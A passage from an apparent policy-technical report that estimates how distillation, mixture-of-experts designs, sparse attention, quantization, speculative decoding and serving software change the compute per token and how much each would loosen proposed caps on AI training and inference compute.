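The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. VibeThinker-3B solved 123 of 128 programming problems from LeetCode contests in April and May 2026 on the first attempt. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, the contests took place after the model's training had finished. It is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers. Memorisation is harder to rule out on older tests, because a filter for overlapping text can miss a reworded problem. But new contest problems still resemble old ones, and gains in reasoning may not carry over to other kinds of work. DeepSeek's early distilled models improved at logical reasoning, while several got worse at understanding text or extracting information from it.

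Agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps using software tools, are another weak point. On τ³-Banking, a test of customer service for a bank, Inkling-Small succeeds 15.5% of the time and Inkling 23.7%. Inkling-Small writes 5,100 tokens per attempt, compared with 8,400 for Inkling. If each retry succeeded at these rates, Inkling-Small would still need 3.7 times fewer operations per success, but it probably fails some tasks every time.

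The compute saved also depends on how many tokens the student writes. On a short problem, VibeThinker-3B could write twelve times as many tokens as DeepSeek V3.2 before losing its compute advantage. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Inkling-Small scores slightly higher than its larger sibling and averages 23,000 output tokens per task against 28,600, so the larger model uses 4.2 times as many operations per task.

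Very small models can lose most of their computing savings by generating more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports 84,000 output tokens per task for a model with 2.8 billion active parameters. That comes to about 4.7 × 10^14 operations. Inkling-Small averages 24,000 tokens per task on the same index, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, which comes to about 5.8 × 10^14 operations. MiniCPM5 has less than a quarter of the active parameters but uses about 80% as many operations per task, and it scores 11 against Inkling-Small's 40. This comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time.

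### How the teacher's computation counts

For the training limit, Aguirre adds the compute used to train the teacher to the compute used to train the student. If the teacher took 9 × 10^26 FLOP and the student took 2 × 10^26, the student's total is 1.1 × 10^27, which exceeds the limit even though each training run was within it. This prevents developers from getting around the limit by splitting the work between two models.

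The rule is less strict than it sounds. A developer could choose a smaller teacher, which sometimes works just as well. Aguirre also stops tracing the computation back wherever a human has significantly changed the input, so developers might argue that their staff had edited the solutions. And a regulator would have to know which model was the teacher. Li offers a possible check, since models that share ancestry tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts, but considers individual results suggestive, not conclusive.

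Training doesn't count toward the rate cap, so once the student is in service, only its own operations do. The cap would barely slow the teacher's work either. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters that writes a million solutions of 20,000 tokens each performs about 4 × 10^21 operations, which takes 40 seconds at 10^20 FLOP/s.

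## Mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention

Distillation lowers the operations per token by replacing a large model with a small one. A mixture-of-experts model stays large, but only part of it runs for each token. Sparse attention makes a similar saving, because a new token doesn't need a detailed comparison with every earlier token. Like distillation, both methods lower f.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

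A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own and usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. It handles each token in three steps:

1. A small network called the router computes a score for every expert from x, the list of numbers that represents the token.
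2. The router selects the K experts with the highest scores.
3. Only these experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

output = shared expert(x) + sum over the K chosen experts of weight × expert(x)

Many models include a shared expert, which processes every token. Developers don't assign subjects to the other experts, which specialise during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's fourth generation of models, describes a large version, V4-Pro, with 384 experts and one shared expert in each of its 61 layers. Its router selects six of the 384 for each token.

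Leaving out attention over earlier tokens, the cost is:

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters outside the experts + expert parameters × share of experts chosen)

The sum in brackets is the number of active parameters. Mistral Large 4, an open model, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Mistral (2026). One token therefore takes about 1.04 × 10^11 operations. Using every parameter would take 2.1 × 10^12, about 20 times as many. (The preview version had 49 billion active parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), which makes the ratio 21.) Under a performed-operations cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the released model could process about 960 million tokens per second, compared with 48 million if it used all its parameters.

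The saving is smaller than the share of experts selected suggests, because every token also uses the parameters outside the experts. Mistral Small 4 selects 4 of 128 experts, or one in 32, but uses 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters, or one in 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published dimensions imply that experts account for about 28 billion of its 49 billion active parameters. Selecting fewer experts could therefore cut the operations per token by at most a little more than half, unless DeepSeek also shrank the rest of the model.

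### How large a dense model it replaces

A sparse model usually performs worse than a dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the real gain from Mistral Large 4 is probably smaller than the ratio of 20. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares very small models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A sparse model with 85 million parameters reached 33.93. A dense model of the same total size reached 29.36, but used about 93 times as many operations in its feed-forward networks. A dense model with the same number of operations as the sparse one reached 34.49, so at this scale the extra parameters helped only slightly.

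The gain is much larger in bigger models. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They define a sparse design's efficiency leverage as:

leverage = training computation of a dense model / training computation of a sparse model with the same loss

If both models train on the same number of tokens, leverage is also the ratio of their operations per token, which is what matters for a rate cap. To test their prediction of a leverage above 7, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of tests. It has about 21 times as many parameters as it uses for each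 token, but the dense model it replaces does only about 7 times as many operations per token as it does.

An earlier model, DeepSeekMoE, shows a smaller gain. It has 16 billion parameters, uses 2.8 billion of them per token, and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. It therefore reduces computation by a factor of 2.5, which is less than the 5.7 suggested by the ratio of its total parameters to those it uses.

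With a leverage of 7, Mistral Large 4 would match a dense model of about 370 billion parameters, roughly a third of its total size. This estimate is a long extrapolation from a model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and it may be too low because Tian and colleagues found that leverage grows with training compute.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, found that sparse models using about 20% of their parameters for each token beat dense models of equal total size, though sparse models are usually weaker. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, giving sparse and dense models the same training computation. Because a sparse model needs less computation per token, it can train on several times as many tokens with the same total computation, and the extra data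 helps make up for the unused parameters. The comparison is relevant to Aguirre's scheme, which would limit training computation for both kinds of model.

However, developers may not have that much more text. Li and colleagues trained their sparse models on the same data repeatedly and still beat the dense models. But *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that, among models with up to about a billion active parameters, sparse models overfit repeated data more than dense ones do, learning more of its accidental details at the expense of general patterns.

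The two groups reached different conclusions about how sparse a model should be because they held different things constant. Li and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, which suits a developer who is short of memory, and found the best results with about 20% of the model active. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also describes an optimum, beyond which activating a larger share of the model makes it worse. Tian and colleagues fixed the operations per token and added more experts. Their results improved with every reduction in the share of experts active, down to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. A rate cap limits operations but not memory, so it would favor the sparser designs.

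*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) observes that total parameters in mixture-of-experts models are growing faster than active ones. Between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, total parameters rose from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion, while active parameters rose from 37 billion to 49 billion. In Alibaba's Qwen line, the total rose from 235 billion to 397 billion while the active count fell from 22 billion to 17 billion. Developers have therefore used much of the efficiency gain to make models stronger instead of reducing the compute per token.

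A developer gains a lot by switching from dense to sparse models, but can make that switch only once. Further sparsity still helps, but Tian and colleagues' fitted curve shows diminishing returns. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash suggests that other improvements now matter more. It has 13 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3.2 has 2.8 times as many, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the base version of V4-Flash scores higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. The ratio of total to active parameters is 22 in V4-Flash and 18 in V3.2, so greater sparsity can explain only a small part of the improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes it to better data and training as well as changes to the architecture.

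V4-Flash also complicates the finding in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that factual recall depends mainly on total parameters. It has less than half as many total parameters as V3.2 but scores slightly higher on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual questions (30.1 against 28.3). The larger V4-Pro scores 55.2, so adding parameters may still be the easier way to store facts.

### Why attention costs more in long texts

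Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the number of attention operations grows with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many. This growth matters most for models that reason at length or process large collections of documents.

Sparse attention restricts the full comparison to the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version in which a small component, the lightning indexer, first gives every earlier token a score:

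score = sum over the indexer's heads of weight × max(0, query · key)

The query is a list of numbers computed from the new token, and the key is a list computed from the earlier token. Their product is larger when the two match more closely. The model then applies its main attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), it selects 2,048 tokens, or about 2% of a 100,000-token context. Once the text exceeds 2,048 tokens, the main attention uses the same amount of computation for each new token, however long the text becomes.

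The indexer still has to score every earlier token. It has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic, so each comparison takes little compute, but its total compute grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* therefore proposes sharing the indexer's selections between layers.

DeepSeek's fourth generation also compresses the earlier text, using two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. In one kind, the model merges every 4 tokens into one entry, scores the entries with an indexer and, in V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of them. In the other, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, which number only about 7,800 at a context of one million tokens. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve nearby detail.

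The published dimensions allow a rough count for V4-Pro at that length:

| Part of the computation | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| Indexer | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| Main attention, layers that merge 4 tokens | 0.1 × 10^11 |
| Main attention, layers that merge 128 tokens | 0.6 × 10^11 |
| Total | 2.9 × 10^11 |

Attention thus triples the number of operations per token compared with a short text. Full attention with the same heads would add about 1.6 × 10^13 operations, over 160 times as many as the active parameters require. The indexer now uses more operations than any other component, even though it scores only one entry for every four tokens.

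DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, and V4-Flash needs 10%. The KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, shrinks to 10% of V3.2's size in V4-Pro and 7% in V4-Flash. DeepSeek counts operations in 8-bit equivalents, so part of the reduction may come from lower precision. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving over ordinary attention would be larger.

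These gains, and therefore the value of g, depend heavily on the length of the text. At one million tokens, an operator who switches from V3.2 to V4-Pro gets about 3.7 times as many tokens from the same number of operations. On short texts, where attention accounts for little of the computation, the operator gets about a quarter fewer tokens because V4-Pro has more active parameters.

A model with linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. A fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a growing text, so developers often combine linear layers with ordinary attention layers.

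Sparse and compressed attention can also lose information if the indexer misses a relevant passage or the compression removes important details from it. DeepSeek's results show no obvious damage. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro score 44.7 and 51.5, compared with 40.2 for V3.2. But the newer models also had different training data, so isolating the effect of compression would require comparing them with versions of the same models that use full attention.

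As with small distilled models, extra tokens can cancel a saving per token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tests a method that lets a model restrict which parts of a text it attends to. With the method, V4-Flash's indexer scanned 46% as many positions per step, but the model took 2.78 times as many steps to answer, so the indexer scanned 28% more positions in total. Operations were not counted.

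### Memory, communication and load balancing

A mixture-of-experts model saves operations but not memory, because the router may select any expert for the next token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that adding experts increases memory use but adds hardly any computation. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts that model at about 610 gigabytes even with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and Mistral asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 chips to run it. The model's 52 billion active parameters alone would take about 26 gigabytes at 4 bits. The full memory requirement keeps the model off personal computers but hardly restricts an operator near the cap, who has thousands of chips.

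Small operators also get less out of each chip. If the router selects one expert in s for each token, and all experts are equally popular, Erdil gives the number of experts that a batch of b tokens needs as:

experts read from memory = number of experts × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

For V4-Pro, s is 64. A single token uses 6 of the 384 experts in a layer, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 244, and a batch of 300 uses nearly all of them. At a batch size of 64, the chips read almost two thirds of the experts, but each expert they read processes fewer than two tokens on average, which keeps utilization low.

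Communication between chips can lower utilization further. The experts usually sit on different chips, so each token's data travels to the selected experts and back in every layer. For V4-Pro this is up to 8 megabytes per token. DeepSeek reduces the delay by splitting the experts into groups, so the chips compute with one group while exchanging data for the next. It reports that this makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives without such overlap. The number of operations stays the same, so this gain loosens only an installed-capacity cap.

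The router also has to spread work across the experts. If it sends too many tokens to a few of them, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others wait. Rarely selected experts also learn little during training. DeepSeek corrects imbalance by adjusting the experts' scores during training and adding a small penalty for extreme cases. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, poor balance made the models worse and shifted the best design toward fewer, larger experts. Better routing could therefore improve a model's performance for a given number of operations and keep more chips busy.

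## Quantization, speculative decoding and serving software

Operators can also get more tokens from the same chips without changing a model's design, by keeping the chips busier. Most of this gain comes from higher utilization, so it matters much more under a cap on installed capacity than under a cap on operations performed.

### Why chips wait for memory

A chip that writes text for one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. It can't shorten the wait by writing several tokens of the answer in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. When a chip writes for M requests together, a layer with N × K weights performs 2 × M × N × K operations. With 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, it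 reads 2 × N × K bytes. Therefore:

operations per byte = 2MNK / 2NK = M

When a chip serves a single request, it performs one operation for each byte it reads from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, which can perform 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The H100 can perform about 300. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its memory speed, so chips now spend more of their text generation time waiting for data.

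### How quantization works

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to fetch. The simplest method divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the formula for b bits:

stored integer = round((weight − minimum) / scale)

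scale = (maximum − minimum) / (2^b − 1)

The chip restores a weight by multiplying the integer by the scale and adding the minimum. The table shows this calculation for a group of four weights, where the scale is 0.05 at 4 bits and about 0.003 at 8 bits.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Restored from 4 bits | 8-bit integer | Restored from 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.3000 |
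| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | 78 | −0.0706 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | 143 | 0.1206 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 255 | 0.4500 |

In practice about 128 weights share one scale, so storing it takes little extra memory. But one extreme value can make the whole group less accurate. If the last weight were 4.5, the 4-bit scale would be 0.32, and the two middle weights would both be rounded to 0.02. Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, are harder to quantize than weights because some are up to 100 times larger than average. Better methods, such as GPTQ, use sample text to adjust the weights so that the rounding errors partly cancel.

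If developers quantize only the weights to 4 bits, the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it reads a quarter as many bytes but does the same arithmetic. If they also quantize the activations, the chip can multiply in low precision, which is faster on most recent hardware. Kurtić and colleagues found that 4-bit weights were the cheapest option for requests served one at a time, and that 8-bit weights and activations were best for large batches.

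### How much accuracy it costs

Models lose very little accuracy at 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the models kept at least 99.3% of their average score on two collections of academic tests. With 4-bit weights they kept between 96% and 100%, and the smallest model lost the most.

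Quantization might harm reasoning models more, because a small error early in a long solution can affect everything after it. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found that 8-bit weights and activations were essentially lossless, while the best methods for 4-bit weights reduced accuracy by about 1%. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on school arithmetic, and 3-bit weights were risky throughout.

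*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of quantizing weights. The table gives average scores on six reasoning tests, with the range across methods.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |

The score of 61.2 comes from plain rounding, and every more careful 4-bit method scored above 70. Each test had only 30 to 100 questions, which probably explains why some quantized models beat the originals. 4-bit quantization did worse in *Towards Green AI* (2026), where five of the six methods caused substantial drops on most tasks, while 8-bit models mostly stayed within 2.5% of full precision. Two of the 8-bit methods also used more energy than the 32-bit originals.

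NVIDIA's newer chips can also multiply in 4 bits, which requires 4-bit activations. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes how to recover the lost accuracy by training the 4-bit model on the original model's outputs. This brought several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models back to nearly their 16-bit accuracy. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) improves MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format, cutting its average accuracy gap with NVIDIA's format from 10% to under 1%.

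Quantized models may also produce longer outputs. Excluding plain rounding, the 4-bit methods in Lian and colleagues' tests lengthened the reasoning by 4% to 14% on average, and the 3-bit methods by 19% to 292%. On one test, 4-bit weights produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but the whole run took 292 seconds instead of 285. Liu and colleagues did not find longer outputs where the accuracy loss was minor, though their models were mostly distilled, which could explain the difference. Both groups saw longer outputs at very low precision. Under a performed-operations cap, any lengthening is a pure loss, and 10% more tokens per task means about 9% fewer tasks.

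### How a cap counts low-precision arithmetic

Quantization doesn't change the number of operations. Whether it loosens a cap depends on the unit.

| What the cap counts | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit weights and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, or their rated speed at 16 bits | loosens | loosens |
| Operations performed, all counted equally | no effect | no effect |
| Operations performed, weighted by precision | no effect | loosens |

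The last row matters for Aguirre's proposal because he takes 16-bit numbers as the standard and wants conversion factors for other precisions. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would permit 4 × 10^20 operations per second at 4 bits. An operator who moved all the arithmetic from 16 bits to 4 could then generate four times as many tokens under the same cap. Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, would remove this advantage.

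A regulator could base an installed-capacity cap on each chip's rated speed at the lowest precision it supports. Operators could not then exceed the rated figure by switching to lower precision, though low-bit weights would still reduce the time chips spend waiting for memory. The gain is limited in either case, because going from 16 bits to 4 is a factor of four and accuracy is already poor at 3 bits.

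### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic to check several guesses at once. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, developed it at Google. At DeepMind, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently used the same idea to make a 70-billion-parameter model 2 to 2.5 times faster. It works in four steps:

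1. A small draft model writes k tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all k tokens in parallel, reading its weights once, and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the software accepts the token with probability p / q, or always if p is at least q.
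4. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, using probabilities in proportion to p − q for the tokens where p is larger than q. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

The rule reproduces the large model's output probabilities exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The large model gives each 50%, while the draft model gives A 80% and B 20%. When the draft model proposes A, the software accepts it with probability 0.5 / 0.8, so A is the output 50% of the time. The software always accepts B, which accounts for another 20%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects A and substitutes B, the only token that is more likely under the large model than under the draft model. B is therefore also the output 50% of the time.

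In this example the software accepts 70% of the drafted tokens. If the acceptance rate is a, and it is the same at every position, the expected number of tokens from one check is:

tokens per check = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 5, this is 3.69 tokens. The large model did the arithmetic for six positions to produce them, so each token took 6 / 3.69 = 1.63 times as many operations as in ordinary decoding. The table repeats the calculation for other values, assuming that the draft model takes no time or computation and that the chip has unused arithmetic capacity. The last column follows from the operations per token.

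| Acceptance rate | Drafted tokens | Speed | Operations per token | Output under a performed-operations cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.96× | 1.53× | 65% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.44× | 1.23× | 81% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.69× | 1.63× | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.86× | 1.60× | 63% |

Speculative decoding thus loosens a cap on installed capacity but makes an operator reach a cap on performed operations sooner. An operator already at a cap on performed operations would draft only a few tokens or stop drafting. Operators might still accept the extra operations for urgent work, because the method makes a single copy of a model write faster. Aguirre is concerned about speed, but a cap on performed operations would hardly prevent this speedup, since one stream stays far below 10^20 FLOP/s even with 60% more operations per token.

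Gains in practice are smaller than in the table. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the technique's speedup in vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic problems, the speedup fell from 1.73 times with a single request to 1.21 times with a batch of 128. On reasoning problems, with moderate batches, the best drafting method made a similarly sized model 1.64 to 1.80 times faster.

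They also tried drafting a tree of alternatives, so that the large model checks 21 tokens at once instead of 3. On a single request, this raised the speedup from 1.65 times to 1.85 times. At a batch size of 64, it made generation slower than without speculation on every workload. The tree yielded 2.92 tokens per check, which works out to roughly 7 times the usual operations per token. The narrower draft yielded 2.25 tokens per check, or roughly 1.8 times the usual operations per token.

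The guarantee of unchanged output also holds only approximately, because chips round intermediate results differently depending on how they group the work. Even without speculation, Liu and colleagues found that the same prompts produced answers averaging 737 tokens when run one at a time and 674 in batches of 32. The variation has no consistent direction, so it shouldn't affect how much the cap loosens each year.

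### What serving software does

Serving software controls which requests the chips handle together and where their data goes. Suppose four requests need answers of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. Simple software starts them together and admits no new requests until the longest answer ends, so over 1,000 steps the four places in the batch are in use only 40% of the time on average. An important technique called continuous batching gives each place to the next waiting request as soon as its current answer ends.

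Large batches also need memory for the KV cache. Software that reserves one continuous stretch of memory per request must leave enough for the longest possible answer. Liu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in their speculation tests needs about 15 gigabytes for weights and 128 kilobytes of cache per token. A cache for 8,192 tokens takes about a gigabyte, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold around 60 requests. But answers to typical chat prompts averaged about 700 tokens. Paged memory divides the cache into small blocks, assigns them only as the text grows, and records their locations in a table. The same chip can then hold about 700 answers of average length, leaving aside prompts and working memory.

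Prompt caching saves operations as well as time, so it loosens both kinds of cap. A token's stored values depend only on the tokens before it, so two requests that begin with the same text can share the values for that beginning. A change near the start makes the stored values for everything after it unusable. DeepSeek's service found more than half of its input tokens already stored, and agents can benefit even more. If an agent takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens and sends the whole history again, the model processes 2.55 million input tokens without caching. With caching, it processes 100,000, though attention to the older text still takes some computation.

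Reading and writing also interfere with each other, because reading a long prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy and delays the responses it is writing for other users. Operators can split the prompt into pieces and process them between writing steps, or assign reading and writing to separate groups of chips. NVIDIA says the second arrangement lets operators choose the best configuration for each phase. Like continuous batching and paged memory, this separation mainly raises utilization.

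### Gains on unchanged hardware

The best public record of these gains is MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes it as open-source and peer-reviewed. Each test uses a fixed model, so repeated results on the same hardware isolate the effect of software. The fixed models also make MLPerf a possible template for regulators. NVIDIA compared results for its GB300 system from September 2025 and April 2026. The company itself selected the results and divided them by the number of chips.

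| Model and test | Tokens per second per chip, v5.1 | Tokens per second per chip, v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

In the server test, requests arrive over time and users must get their answers at a set speed, while the offline test has no such limits. DeepSeek-R1's server speed rose from 50% of its offline speed to 82%, and Llama's from 76% to 96%. Much of the largest gain therefore came from meeting response times without slowing the chips, and little of the gap between server and offline speed is left. The offline gains of 21% and 68% better indicate how much more work the hardware can do. The first GB300 results also came soon after the system's launch, when its software had the most room to improve,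 and no other vendor submitted DeepSeek-R1 results for comparison.

NVIDIA attributes the improvement to faster low-level routines and to dividing requests among chips more effectively. Neither changes the number of operations much, so these gains probably loosen only a cap on installed capacity. The Decoder contrasts them with a 3.1-fold gain that AMD reported from a new chip design. A cap measured in rated chip speed would already count whatever part of AMD's gain came from faster arithmetic.

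Tests run every six months can miss changes in between. SemiAnalysis notes that new versions of serving software may appear only days apart, and it built InferenceMAX to repeat its measurements continuously. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the project, since renamed InferenceX, covers hundreds of chips. Under a cap on installed capacity, such continuous testing would show a regulator how fast utilization was rising on the chips that operators already own.

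### Why the gains don't multiply

A fourfold gain from 4-bit weights and a 3.69-fold gain from speculation multiply only in some cases, as the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 shows. Reading the 16-bit weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds per token. Each step takes as long as the reading or the total arithmetic, whichever is longer. With 4-bit weights, reading takes 1.2 milliseconds. Speculation with five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8 requires six times as much arithmetic per request in each step. The table gives the total tokens per second across all requests, ignoring the draft model and the KV cache.

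| Method | 1 request | 64 requests | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 210 | 13,300 | 62,500 |
| 4-bit weights | 830 | 53,300 | 62,500 |
| Speculative decoding | 770 | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| Both | 3,100 | 38,400 | 38,400 |

The gains from quantization and speculative decoding multiply only when the chip serves a single request. At 64 simultaneous requests, adding speculative decoding to 4-bit weights slows the service, because the smaller weights have already removed most of the wait for memory and rejected tokens reduce the computation available for other requests. At 300 requests, neither method helps because the batch alone keeps the chip busy.

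Measurements on real systems show the same effect. Ma (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured energy use on H100 and H200 chips with batches of up to 64. Speculation saved less energy as batches grew, and with drafters that propose whole blocks of tokens, it eventually used more energy than it saved. Long texts are a partial exception because each request has its own KV cache to read. In *PAPI*'s (2025) analysis, batching and speculation together pushed the weight layers of a 30-billion-parameter model to the chip's arithmetic limit, but attention was still limited by memory bandwidth.

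Two gains occasionally reinforce each other. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and needs at least two A100s, which must exchange data for every token. At 4 bits it takes 35 gigabytes and fits on one A100. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), avoiding this exchange can help more than the quantization itself.

These methods also cannot raise utilization above 100%. An operator who started at 10% and improved 2.77-fold every six months would reach that limit in about 14 months. A cap stated in 16-bit speed leaves somewhat more room. If a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, 4-bit arithmetic can reach 400% of the 16-bit rating. An operator running 16-bit arithmetic at 11% utilization could then speed up about 25-fold by switching to 4 bits and reaching the practical maximum of 70%. Operators who already compute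 in 8 bits, as DeepSeek does, are only one halving away from 4 bits.

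## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls, and how much of the fall a cap feels

Developers of closed models rarely publish how many operations a task takes, so researchers mostly estimate efficiency from prices. They choose a fixed capability, such as a score on a named test, and track its price over time. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from less than a factor of two to a factor of 900. Only part of any such fall loosens a rate cap, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices.

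### What the price studies measured

In 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI published the widest range of estimates. They set score thresholds on six benchmarks, such as the original GPT-4's score, and fitted a trend to the price per token of the cheapest model that reached each threshold. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The fitted price of matching GPT-4's score on this benchmark fell 40-fold per year. Across all 21 combinations of benchmark and threshold, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of about 47-fold.

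A price per token ignores how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore measured the expected cost of one correct solution:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds

The term n, tokens per completed task, adjusts for failed attempts in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting declines as 24.5-fold per year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold per year on the harder competition problems of AIME 2024.

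Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cheapest way might be a small model that reasons at length or a large one that answers briefly. The lowest cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) extends the trend to five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data start in 2023 and everything earlier is extrapolation.

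Their main example is much faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score just under 18 months later. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* gives the newer model's cost as $0.0004 per question, which makes the fall 750-fold, or over 80-fold per year. The same article reports that the declines slow from 66% per quarter at first to 32% after two years. Those rates are equivalent to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold per year.

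Much lower estimates come from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, who built a price index of the kind statistical agencies use for computers. It combines 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. In simplified form, the regression is:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how prices change when capability stays the same. From January 2025 to July 2026 they fell by 0.51 log points per year, so the price of a given capability fell by a factor of 1.7 each year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). An earlier version of the paper gave 0.73 log points, but it included a final month whose prices came from a different source. Zhu has since removed that month.

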